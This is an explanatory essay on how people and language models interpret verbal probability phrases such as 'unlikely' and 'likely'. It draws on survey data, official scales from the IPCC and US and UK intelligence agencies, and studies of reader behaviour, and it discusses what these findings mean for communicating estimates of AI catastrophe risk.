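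Measuring the difference in percentage points is more useful for decisions like whether to carry an umbrella, where what matters is which side of some threshold the probability falls on. Ratios are more useful when the harm is very large and even a small probability might justify action, as Toby Ord argued in the case of existential risks. If an expert calls a catastrophe "highly unlikely", readers whose interpretations differ by only a few points could disagree about whether the danger deserves some attention or should dominate policy.

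"Highly unlikely" also shows how a few stray answers can affect a standard deviation. Its standard deviation is 12.4 points, compared with 11.3 for "unlikely", even though most of its answers lie closer together. Kucharski suspected that some people had misread it as "highly likely". In his own analysis he removed any answer more than four standard deviations from the phrase's mean, while Thimons kept every answer. If everyone else's answers had a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 8 points, just 1.4% of respondents answering 90% would raise the standard deviation to about 12.4, but the range from 1 to 20% would hardly change.

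### Which phrase is stronger?

The pairs in the first part of the quiz show that people disagree even when they don't have to choose a number. Quiz takers compared "likely" with "probable" 473 times and chose "likely" as the stronger word 53% of the time, according to the Claude analysis. Tossing a fair coin 473 times would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so this is not good evidence that people consider either word stronger. Kucharski reports almost a 50/50 split between "could happen" and "might happen" in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, so a forecaster could not convey a change of mind by switching from one to the other.

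The Claude analysis used all 51,740 choices to place the phrases on a single scale, with a method called the Bradley–Terry model. Each phrase *i* gets a strength *s*ᵢ, and the model estimates the strengths that best fit this rule:

P(people choose *i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

When two phrases are equally strong, people pick each as the stronger one half the time, and as the gap grows they pick the stronger phrase more often. On this scale, people pick "could happen" over "unlikely" 88% of the time and "probable" over "better than even" 78% of the time. They pick "about even" over "may happen" only 61% of the time, even though nearly everyone puts "about even" at 50%.

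Across the whole group, however, ranking the phrases by these strengths gives almost the same order as ranking them by their median percentages. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. People broadly agree on which phrases are stronger, apart from near-synonyms, but disagree about how much probability each one conveys. The phrases may therefore be adequate for a report that only ranks dangers from most to least probable, but they are less useful when a reader has to weigh a danger against the cost of preventing it.

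Respondents also sometimes contradicted themselves. The Claude analysis compared each person's choices between two phrases with the percentages they gave later. The choices matched the percentages 99% of the time when a person's percentages for the two phrases differed by more than 40 points, but only 73% of the time when they differed by less than 5. This is some evidence that a phrase has no exact value even in one person's head, though the two tasks are different and people may take less care over a quick choice. The quiz can't show how much of the spread in the percentages comes from this inconsistency, because nobody gave a percentage for the same phrase twice.

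### How far to trust the surveys

Kucharski's respondents chose to take a quiz about probability words. About 77% said English was their first language, and Thimons notes that they were highly educated and mostly from Britain and the United States. The sample is large enough to give precise medians for people like these, but its size doesn't make it representative of the public. People who take such quizzes may think about probability more carefully than others, in which case the general public would probably disagree more about what the phrases mean.

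The reader characteristics Kucharski recorded explain little of the disagreement. For the same phrase, Americans gave estimates about 1.03 times as high as Britons did, and people aged 55 to 64 gave estimates about 0.97 times as high as those aged 35 to 44. Estimates also showed some trend with education. Kucharski doubts that differences this small matter. Two readers from the same country and age group could still give very different estimates for "realistic possibility", so knowing the audience would not help a writer much.

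Most people also answer in round numbers. More than half of the percentages in Kucharski's data are multiples of 10, almost a third end in 5, and one person in five rounded every answer. Rounding can exaggerate a disagreement, since people who think 72% and 73% may answer 70% and 75%, or hide one, since people who think 68% and 72% may both answer 70%. Rounding alone could not produce a range from 25% to 80%, but it is a reason to give little weight to a five-point difference between two medians.

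Rounding distorts the data more near zero. The files from TidyTuesday's *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), which Thimons used, store every answer as a whole number. Someone who thinks "almost no chance" means one in 10,000 is recorded as answering 0% or 1%, which is at most one percentage point from the answer of someone who thinks it means one in 100. The ratios in the table may therefore understate how much readers differ about very small risks, a serious limitation for anyone applying the results to catastrophes.

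The most obvious objection is that people don't normally read these phrases in a list. Someone who sees 19 of them in a row may space out the answers to keep them distinct, and has no event in mind that might make one reading more sensible than another. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words Dataset* partly addresses this by using sentences about whether it would rain tomorrow. Its 123 respondents, mostly undergraduates, gave medians close to Kucharski's, at 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely". The middle half of their answers ran from 65 to 75% for "likely", from 60 to 75% for "probable", from 10 to 30% for "unlikely" and from 1 to 5% for "almost no chance". But rain is familiar and mostly harmless, and people can read the same phrase differently when it describes a different kind of event.

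### Language models as readers and writers

Many people now ask AI systems to draft or summarise reports, so a phrase may pass through a language model before reaching a reader. In the journal *npj Complexity*, Mayank Kejriwal and two colleagues compared how models and people interpret 17 phrases. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, ERNIE-4.0 and several LLaMA models, according to Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an account from the researchers' university. Each model put numbers on the phrases in dozens of scenarios, some in English and some in Chinese. The researchers found a statistically significant difference from people's answers for 13 of the 17 phrases. The models' answers agreed with people's on extreme phrases, such as "almost certain", and differed most on those in the middle.

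Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance while a human reader assumes about 65%. In Kucharski's data, the median reading of "likely" is 75% and 80% is well within the usual range, so the model in this example uses the word much as many people do. Two people could easily differ more from each other than either does from the model.

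Ballon's account opens with an imaginary doctor who writes that serious side effects are "unlikely", meaning a 1 or 2% chance. An AI assistant turns this into a warning of "a meaningful risk", and a patient hesitates over a vaccine. But only about a tenth of Kucharski's respondents put "unlikely" at 5% or below, so most patients would have taken even the doctor's original wording to mean a much higher risk than intended.

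In 2026, Petridis and colleagues tested 19 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 phrases, ten times per phrase, and compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's figures for people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. Answers also varied more between models for "possible" than for any other phrase.

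The human figures come from studies done long before these models existed, and Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's usage may have changed since. Kucharski's more recent data allow a rough check. People's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% in the older studies and about 92% among Kucharski's respondents, compared with about 96% for the models. For this pair, recent human readers are closer to the models than to the older studies. For "probable" and "improbable", the totals are 84% in the older studies, 85% among Kucharski's respondents and 91% for the models, so change over time can't explain the models' higher total.

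A model that summarises a report has to choose probability phrases as well as interpret them. To test both, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average difference of 4.5 points between the two numbers, and Claude Opus 4.5 was off by 6.6 points. Four of the smaller models were off by 26 to 28 points, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which gives an average error of 25.

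An error of 4.5 points is small compared with the spread among human readers, so a better model would remove only part of the problem. If GPT-5.5 turned a 30% estimate into "unlikely" in a summary, readers could still take the word to mean anything from 5% to 30%. Ballon reports that Kejriwal suggests an AI system should ask users what they mean by a vague phrase, or print a numerical range beside it.

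## Why does the same phrase mean different things in different sentences?

People who took Kucharski's quiz did not know what events the phrases described, but knowing would not necessarily have made them agree more. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, report that for most phrases, people's answers vary more when the phrase describes a particular event than when it stands alone. Beyth-Marom found this with political forecasters, and Brun and Teigen found it with students. Wark's inconclusive check had pointed slightly the other way. Answers probably vary more because readers have different ideas about the event as well as about the phrase.

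Some of the variation follows a pattern. People read a phrase differently depending on how common the event is and how harmful it would be. They also react differently to two phrases that express about the same probability if one draws attention to the event happening and the other to it not happening.

### Common and rare events

A base rate is how often events of a certain kind normally happen. To test whether base rates affect how people read a phrase, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, first gave professional weather forecasters some medical statements. The US National Weather Service allows "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30, 40 or 50%. Even so, according to Wallsten and Budescu, the forecasters took a "chance" that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than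 broken to mean 39% on average, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18%.

A life-threatening reaction is much rarer and much worse than a sprain, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered. In a second experiment, students judged matched forecasts that differed only in how probable a separate group had thought the events were, and the base rate still affected their judgments. In Wallsten and Budescu's example, people take "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains to mean a higher probability in December than in October.

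The students' answers looked like some kind of average of the phrase's usual meaning and the base rate:

reading = *w* × (meaning of the phrase alone) + (1 − *w*) × (base rate)

Suppose a reader thinks "likely" by itself means 75% and gives that meaning a weight *w* of 0.8. If it rains on 50% of days in London and 5% of days in Cairo, the reader will take "rain is likely" to mean 70% in London and 61% in Cairo.

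Some adjustment of this kind is sensible. A reader who thinks forecasters use "likely" for anything from 60 to 90% can reasonably guess that a forecaster who calls rain likely in Cairo means something near 60%. But the forecaster already knows that Cairo is dry, so a reader who goes below 60% is counting the climate twice. A percentage leaves less room for such guesses, but Windschitl and Weber found that context can change how certain people feel about an event even when they are given a percentage (*The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*).

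Wallsten and colleagues found that base rates strongly affected how people interpreted "possible" and phrases for higher probabilities, but had a much weaker effect on low phrases such as "rarely". Base rates may therefore matter more when someone calls an AI catastrophe "possible" than when someone calls it "unlikely".

### Mild and grave outcomes

Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of severity from that of the base rate. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, tried to separate them by asking people what probability their doctor had in mind when using phrases such as "slight chance" about various illnesses. Weber (1994) explains in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* that most people gave a higher number for a slight chance of gastric disturbances than for a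 slight chance of skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought they were equally prone to both gave the higher number for skin cancer. Severity raised their estimates, an effect hidden in the other answers by the difference in base rates.

Weber's explanation is that underestimating a grave risk does more harm than overestimating it. A patient who worries too much about skin cancer has a few unnecessary check-ups, while one who worries too little may die. Suppose a patient thinks "slight chance" could equally well mean anything from 0 to 20%. If errors in both directions are equally harmful, the best single estimate is 10%. If each point of underestimation is three times as harmful as a point of overestimation, the best estimate is 15%, because the true figure is then three times as likely to be below it as above it. This would be a good reason to act as though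 the risk were 15%, but a weaker reason to believe that the doctor meant 15%, which is what the researchers asked about.

In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag (2003) describe a result from Weber and Hilton's work that Weber's summary leaves out. After people learned that the base rates were equal, their estimates first rose with the severity of the illness, then fell as the illnesses became life-threatening.

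Patt and Schrag also found lower readings for a grave event in their own experiment, with 152 science students at Boston University. The event was either a hurricane striking near Boston or snow flurries in September. Half the students played a television weather forecaster who believed the event had a 10% probability, and chose a phrase to describe that probability. The other half played viewers who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and chose a range of probabilities. Those playing forecasters used stronger words for the hurricane, but those playing viewers took the same phrase to mean a lower probability for it, most often choosing 1 to 10% for the hurricane and 10 to 33% for the flurries. Patt and Schrag conclude that speakers exaggerate grave dangers and that listeners expect this and correct for it.

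The viewers may instead have answered as they did because they thought a hurricane in Boston was rarer than flurries. Patt and Schrag did not ask them about this. But a lower base rate would not easily explain why the forecasters used stronger words for the hurricane, because Windschitl and Weber's participants chose weaker words for the same percentage when the event seemed less common. In 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner ran experiments that varied an event's severity without changing its base rate, and found that people took a phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was severe.

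The evidence therefore suggests that severity raises people's estimates when base rates are equal, but it is less clear for fatal outcomes. In Weber and Hilton's study, estimates fell for life-threatening illnesses, and Wallsten and Budescu cite a study in which cancer patients responded similarly to phrases about a blood transfusion whether the side effect was illness or death. Weber and Hilton also found large differences between contexts that neither severity nor base rate explained.

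If readers do lower their estimates for the most serious events, the errors won't cancel out across a list of dangers. Patt and Schrag imagine that the hurricane would cause $10 million of damage and the flurries $10,000, and that each has a 10% chance of happening. If the public takes the chances to be 5% for the hurricane and 15% for the flurries, it underestimates the expected damage from the hurricane by $500,000 and overestimates that from the flurries by only $500.

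### Phrases that point towards or away from an event

Directionality was behind Kent's worry about calling a 30% chance "unlikely". Teigen (2025) recalls in the lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* that he introduced the term in a 1987 talk about two imaginary economic forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had a higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price did reach $20, and two-thirds of them said the first forecaster had been more right. The first forecaster got more credit despite seeming to give the event a lower probability, because "possible" points towards the event and "not quite certain" points away from it.

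Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun later devised a test for directionality in which people complete a sentence with a reason. After "It is unlikely that there will be a flood, because", people usually explain why there won't be one, for example that it has rained less than last year. After "There is a chance of a flood, because", they usually explain why there might be. A phrase is negative if most of the reasons explain why the event might not happen, and positive if most explain why it might. Teigen reports that people agree about the direction of a phrase even when they disagree about its probability.

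Listeners can also infer what the speaker recommends from a phrase's direction. People will try a treatment that has "some possibility" of helping but not one whose benefit is "somewhat uncertain". Teigen considers this an advantage of words, since a doctor can convey a probability and a recommendation at once. It is less of an advantage in a report meant to inform readers without steering them.

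Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, tested whether direction changes what people do. They compared the negative phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses for low probabilities with positive ones such as "a small probability". Among 196 Americans and 198 British students, the two sets conveyed similar probabilities at the three lowest levels. Then 55 other people played a game in which they read landslide forecasts and decided whether to evacuate an area. They gained 20 points for evacuating before a landslide, and lost 5 for evacuating needlessly and 50 for staying when a landslide came. If *p* is the probability of a landslide, evacuating is the better choice when

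20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > −50*p*

which means whenever *p* is above one in 15, or about 7%.

Players evacuated more often when the forecast used a positive phrase. They failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions, compared with 11% for negative phrases, but evacuated needlessly in 31%, compared with 17%. They made more mistakes overall with the positive phrases but still scored higher, because the penalty for a missed landslide was so large. Whether the extra caution helps therefore depends on the penalty for a false alarm. If landslides were equally common under both wordings, the positive phrases would have lost their advantage once the penalty for a needless evacuation exceeded about 25 points. Players found the negative phrases more useful for making decisions, but they trusted the positive ones more and, after a mistake, placed less blame on forecasters who had used them.

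### Climate forecasts and the appearance of disagreement

Negative phrases can also make a speaker seem to be contradicting someone. In an earlier study by Juanchich, Teigen and a colleague, people more often called a 30% probability "unlikely" when someone else had just said 50%, and "a chance" when someone had said 10%. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether listeners, in turn, take "unlikely" as a sign that scientists disagree. The researchers ran eight preregistered experiments, recording their plans in advance, with 4,150 participants.

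In the first, 301 UK residents judged two phrases that the IPCC recommends, "unlikely" and "the likelihood is low", and two alternatives, "a small probability" and "a small possibility". The average estimates for the four phrases were between 15% and 19% and did not differ significantly. But 91% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why a flood would not happen, as did 86% of those who saw "the likelihood is low", which contains no negation. Only 43% did so for "a small probability" and 21% for "a small possibility", so "a small probability" was only weakly positive.

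The participants also imagined a television discussion in which a climate scientist used one of the phrases about a temperature rise of 3°C. When the phrase was "unlikely", 53% thought the speaker disagreed with the other scientists, compared with 35% for "the likelihood is low" and about a quarter for the two positive phrases.

Experiment 2 repeated these tasks with 481 people and two phrases. People took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability (24% on average) than "a small possibility" (19%). Yet 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the speaker disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility".

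One reason may be that people use "unlikely" for outcomes that no evidence supports. Participants saw a chart of sea-level rises projected by 200 climate models, ranging from 50 to 90 cm, and chose an amount to complete a sentence. For "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by", 60% chose an amount that no model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Of those who chose such an amount, 46% thought that the speaker disagreed with other scientists, compared with 30% of the rest. People who answered three questions about the chart correctly chose extreme amounts just as often as everyone else, so misreading the chart does not explain these choices.

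Other phrases are also hard to interpret when they describe amounts. Teigen described to students a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. Asked how much it was "possible" to win, 80% wrote $1,000. They gave the same answer when asked how much it was "almost impossible" to win. In a study of highway costs, 79% of participants called a cost between $100 million and $110 million "likely", though the chart they were looking at gave it a probability of only 16%. Few called the highest or lowest costs likely, though each of those ranges also had a probability of 16%. People seem to use "likely" for a typical amount, whatever its probability. Surveying people only on what percentage "likely" means would not reveal this.

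An imagined discussion might encourage people to see disagreement, so in experiment 3 the researchers put the forecasts in newspaper headlines. The 414 participants estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with each forecast. For a temperature rise in Australia, participants inferred much more agreement and stronger evidence from "a small possibility" than from "unlikely". For a fall in African rainfall, the difference in agreement was small and the difference in evidence was not significant.

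A writer could avoid "unlikely" by describing the opposite outcome as "likely". This helped in experiment 4, which had 497 participants. They thought more scientists would agree that warming was "likely" to be less than 2°C than that it was "unlikely" to be more, although the two statements are equivalent. It didn't help in experiment 5, where 802 participants each read one of four IPCC forecasts about warming of 3°C and the "likely" statement contained a "not".

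| Wording | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Said the forecast drew attention to 3°C being reached | Average concern, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| Small probability of reaching 3°C | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| 10–33% probability of reaching 3°C | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| Likely not to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

Like the positive phrase, the numerical range made the forecast seem more widely accepted than "unlikely" did, and drew attention to the possibility of 3°C. But concern about climate change did not differ significantly between the four groups, which surprised the researchers. One participant said the negative wording could itself be alarming, because it sounded like a denial of how serious the problem was.

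This result counts against Juanchich's claim in the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language* (2025) that calling such events "unlikely" may make people less willing to support action. The landslide game gives the claim some support, but the game had only 55 players and involved a different kind of decision.

Experiment 6 tested whether prior beliefs matter, using 873 people and forecasts based on either low or high greenhouse gas emissions. For temperature, participants inferred more agreement and better evidence from "a small probability" than from "unlikely" only in the low-emissions forecast, which predicted less warming than they expected. The effect was not significant for winter rainfall. Participants did think "a small probability" was meant to cause more concern, but this doesn't mean they felt more concerned themselves.

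The apparent disagreement may instead reflect people's prior beliefs. Someone who expects severe warming may hear "it is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C" as a reassuring claim that most scientists would reject. That person would report low agreement with the statement without thinking scientists are divided about the climate. The larger effect in the low-emissions forecast fits this explanation. Juanchich and colleagues also caution that they tested only UK adults, and that climate scientists and policymakers might respond differently.

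### Rare and grave outcomes

These experiments concerned climate, weather, medicine and similar subjects, so applying them to AI risk is an extrapolation. An AI catastrophe would be more severe than anything the participants judged, and it has no past frequency to serve as a base rate, so readers have to choose their own comparison. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies that did not destroy humanity may read "possible" as a much lower probability than someone who compares it with the extinction of other species. Severity might raise both readers' estimates, as it did in Harris and Corner's experiments, or lower them, as it did for life-threatening illnesses in Weber and Hilton's.

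The evidence on directionality is easier to apply. If two researchers both put the probability of a catastrophe at 10%, one might call it "unlikely" and the other might write that there is "a small chance" of it. Readers could take both phrases to mean about the same probability and still see "unlikely" as a reason to dismiss the danger. This supports Toby Ord's complaint that "highly unlikely" makes a risk sound small enough to ignore. The effect may be weaker for the lowest probabilities, since Juanchich and colleagues' 2020 study of attention found no significant difference between "exceptionally unlikely" and its positive equivalents in forecasts about passing an exam.

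The word "unlikely" might also lead readers to infer that AI researchers disagree. In climate science, the same inference would be wrong about forecasts that most experts accept. AI researchers do disagree, so readers would be right, but only by accident, and they would still not know how large the disagreement was.

Directionality is a stronger reason to avoid "unlikely" than to use numbers, since "a small probability" did nearly as well as "10–33%" in experiment 5. A number would also specify the size of the risk, but it would not be neutral in direction, because 79% of participants thought the numerical forecast drew attention to 3°C being reached. A researcher who thinks people worry too much about AI could fairly object to that emphasis. Juanchich and colleagues accept that negative phrases suit claims that lack support, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. Some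 writers may likewise call an AI catastrophe "unlikely" to say that it can be set aside, while others mean only that its probability is about 20%, and readers cannot tell which from the word alone.

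## Does an official table of definitions solve the problem?

A reader would know what a writer meant by "unlikely" if they had agreed on a meaning beforehand. Kent's office never adopted his five-grade table, but several official bodies now have scales that define such phrases. Researchers have tested whether readers follow them.

### Three scales in use in 2026

The IPCC's scale comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The panel kept the same ranges for its latest full assessment (Allan, Arias and colleagues, *Summary for Policymakers*, 2021). The next assessment is some way off, since the IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of its first volume for August to October 2026.

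American intelligence agencies use the scale of probability phrases in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments concern staff training and complaint handling and do not change the scale. British agencies use a "probability yardstick", most recently set out in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

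| IPCC | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, 0–10% | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, 0–33% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, about 25–35% |
| About as likely as not, 33–66% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, about 40% to just under 50% |
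| Likely, 66–100% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, about 55–75% |
| Very likely, 90–100% | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, about 80–90% |
| Virtually certain, 99–100% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, about 95% to just under 100% |

The IPCC allows three extra terms: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (over 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The American directive gives each grade a synonym, such as "improbable" for "unlikely".

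### One estimate under three scales

Suppose an analyst puts the probability of some event at 30%. The correct word on all three scales is "unlikely", which means anything up to 33% for the IPCC, 20 to 45% for an American agency and about 25 to 35% for a British one. A reader who took the middle of the range would get 16.5% from the IPCC's scale, about half the analyst's figure, but 32.5% from the American scale and 30% from the British one. The correct word can also differ between scales. At 40%, the analyst would have to write "about as likely as not" for the IPCC, "unlikely" for the American agency and "realistic possibility" for the British one.

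The IPCC's ranges overlap. Anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely", because both terms set only an upper limit. This suits an author who is sure that a probability is below a third but can't say how far below. However, people usually expect a speaker to choose the strongest word that applies, so they may take "unlikely" to exclude "very unlikely" and read it as 10 to 33%. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in "likely", which readers could reasonably assume stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

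Separate ranges avoid this ambiguity but need boundaries. The American scale uses different words for 19% and 21% but the same word for 21% and 44%. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so it has no word for 8% or 38%. Analysts who estimate in steps of five percentage points will encounter a gap only at 50%, which falls between "realistic possibility" and "likely".

The UK Government says it chose terms that match an average reader's understanding, in context, as closely as possible. Kucharski's quiz suggests that the match is poor for lower probabilities. The median readings were 5% for "highly unlikely", 20% for "unlikely" and 60% for "realistic possibility", all outside the official ranges. The quiz gave no context, so it doesn't directly test the claim. Still, someone who has never seen the yardstick will probably read the first two phrases as lower than intended and the third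 as higher.

### Whether readers follow the definitions

David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's scale using sentences from the panel's own reports, including one that said it was "very likely" that heat waves would become more frequent. According to Wintle and colleagues' summary of the results, people's best estimates in a study published in 2012 fell inside the official range 21% of the time without a table, 19% with one, and 30% when the range appeared in the sentence itself. On average, they took "unlikely" to mean 44% and "likely" to mean 54%, although the IPCC's ranges for the two words are at least 33 points apart.

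The 2014 study repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. One group could click on a link to the table, and the other saw the range in brackets after the phrase. People given the link clicked on it only about one time in eight. Readings agreed with the guidelines 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets. The brackets also brought readings in different languages closer together. Readers everywhere took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

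In their 2019 experiment, Wintle and colleagues tested the American scale on 924 members of the public, over half of them in Australia. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the intended probability in each. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats: the phrase alone, the phrase with a link to the full table, the phrase with its range shown when they hovered a mouse over it, or the phrase followed by its range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

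| Study | Scale | No table | Separate table | Range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, 2012 | IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Budescu and colleagues, 2014 | IPCC | not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, 2019 | United States | 59% | 64% | 82% |

The percentages are the shares of readings that agreed with the official range. The hovering format, at 65%, did about as well as the separate table.

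A best estimate can fall inside the official range even if the reader thinks the phrase covers far too much, so Wintle and colleagues also compared whole ranges:

overlap = (width of the part the two ranges share) / (distance from the lowest end to the highest end)

For example, a reader might think "very unlikely" means 1 to 15%, when the official range is 5 to 20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points and together cover 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%. The average overlap was 32% with no table, 39% with the link, 40% with the hovering format and 66% with brackets.

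The separate table helped little because people rarely looked at it. Only 47% of those with the link opened it, and on average they did so for two of the eight sentences. Among people who used it at least once, the overlap rose to 44%, well below the figure for brackets. Even these readers answered most of the questions without checking the table, so the result doesn't show that people ignore a definition they have just read.

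People who saw the brackets could copy the answer, so the result is weaker evidence that they understood the phrases. It is also odd that 18% of their best estimates fell outside a range printed in the sentence they were reading. Budescu and colleagues suggest that readers' prior beliefs about a subject influence their answers, and a range in brackets evidently doesn't remove that influence completely. "Unlikely" had the worst overlap of the four phrases.

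The most striking difference between the studies is among people who had no table. In one study, 59% of their answers fell inside the American ranges, while in the other only 21% fell inside the IPCC's. This is probably because the American ranges are closer to how people already use the words, or because sentences about climate change provoke more disagreement. Wintle and colleagues note that the IPCC's overlapping categories are confusing, but that can't explain the difference, because these people never saw them. An organisation could therefore gain a good deal by choosing its ranges well, even before it tried to get people to read them.

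The format of the ranges matters too. Adam Harris and colleagues found that people's answers were less drawn towards 50% when the IPCC's ranges showed both ends, as in "0–33%", than when they showed only one, as in "<33%".

### Whether writers follow them

A defined scale also fails if the people writing the reports don't keep to it. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts contributing to the panel's latest round of reports and asked them what range of probabilities best represented "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with either "high confidence" or "medium confidence".

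When the phrase came with high confidence, the experts' ranges fell inside the official one 50% of the time for "likely" and 42% for "very unlikely". With medium confidence, the figures were 18% and 20%. This was a strict test, because an expert who answered "60 to 90%" for "likely" would have failed it despite being mostly right. But the average range for "very unlikely" was 16 points wide, compared with 10 for the official range. The definitions are easy to mix up even in writing. Kause and colleagues give the range for "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–10%, which is the official range for "very unlikely".

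The effect of the confidence ratings is more worrying than the errors. All three official systems treat confidence, meaning how good the evidence is, as separate from probability. The IPCC has five confidence levels, the British have three, and ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Rating confidence separately partly answers Lohn's complaint that a single percentage hides how little evidence there is. Mastrandrea and colleagues told IPCC authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Yet the experts in the survey moved both ends of their ranges towards 50% when they saw "medium confidence" instead of "high". According to *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that the distinctions between its sets of terms were unclear.

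American analysts may seldom use their official scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the directive's framework. This is one person's recollection. The author finds the scale's seven grades cumbersome and proposes four. The article describes analysts as "quite unlikely (yes, less than 30 percent of the time)" to consult the standard. "Quite unlikely" is not on the American scale, and the author clarifies the phrase by adding a number.

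Alan Barnes, who worked in Canadian intelligence, tried something similar with his unit between 2004 and 2011. His analysts put a score out of ten after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues relay his account that some analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would think the numbers had been calculated scientifically. They got used to it, and Barnes thought the numbers made people pay closer attention to the judgments. The UK Government says it uses words because of much the same fear, since most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. But its own "unlikely" covers only about ten percentage points, so an analyst who uses the word is already making a fairly precise claim, although readers who don't consult the yardstick can't see how precise it is.

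### What the defined number measures

A table can specify the number behind a word without specifying what the number measures. Dethier (2023) shows in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the IPCC's "likely" sometimes rests on classical statistics and sometimes on Bayesian statistics. A classical 90% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value 90% of the time in the long run. A Bayesian 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and some starting assumptions.

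The IPCC sometimes combines Bayesian and classical results. Its estimate of how much warming humans had caused by 2010–2019 drew on three studies, with 90% intervals of 0.89 to 1.17°C (Bayesian), 0.92 to 1.30°C (classical) and 0.94 to 1.22°C. The panel took the narrowest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three, 0.8 to 1.3°C, and called it "likely". Dethier concludes that "likely" expresses only how well a claim fits the evidence according to whichever method was available, not anyone's degree of belief.

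Estimates of AI catastrophe are degrees of belief. An AI researcher who borrowed the IPCC's vocabulary would be using the same words and probability ranges for a different kind of claim. Some readers might also assume that the researcher's "likely" was based on the kind of statistical work that often supports the IPCC's.

### The proposal for AI safety

In 2024 one writer proposed that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's terms anyway, especially when writing about risk for the public. The writer argued that in AI safety, as in climate science, much of the public disagreement comes from honest confusion about what researchers are claiming. The IPCC had also been using and refining defined terms for some thirty years in a very controversial field. The writer still thought numbers were better more often than not, and wanted the definitions for cases where words came more naturally.

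Some readers suggested the British yardstick as an alternative. The author preferred the IPCC's overlapping ranges, arguing that researchers more often want to say something is at least 66% likely than between 56% and 70% likely. This makes sense for high probabilities, but the IPCC's terms for low probabilities set only an upper limit, and researchers who warn about AI usually want to set a lower limit. For example, Hubinger put the odds of extinction at over 10%, and no term on the IPCC's scale means "at least 10%".

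The scale would also make the best-known estimates less precise. Musk's 20%, Amodei's 10 to 25% and Hinton's 10 to 20% would all become "unlikely", which can also mean 2% under the IPCC's definition. All three men gave their figures as reasons for concern, but "unlikely" would probably sound reassuring to anyone who didn't know the table.

Another commenter suggested replacing the table with the writer's own estimate or range in brackets after the phrase, as in "likely (75%)". Readers would not have to learn a convention, and they could see that the writer had a definite figure in mind. The proposal's author agreed that this was often an improvement. Budescu's and Wintle's experiments also support putting numbers in brackets, but their participants saw the official range, not the writer's own estimate. A writer's own figure should be at least as easy to read correctly, but those studies did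 not test it.

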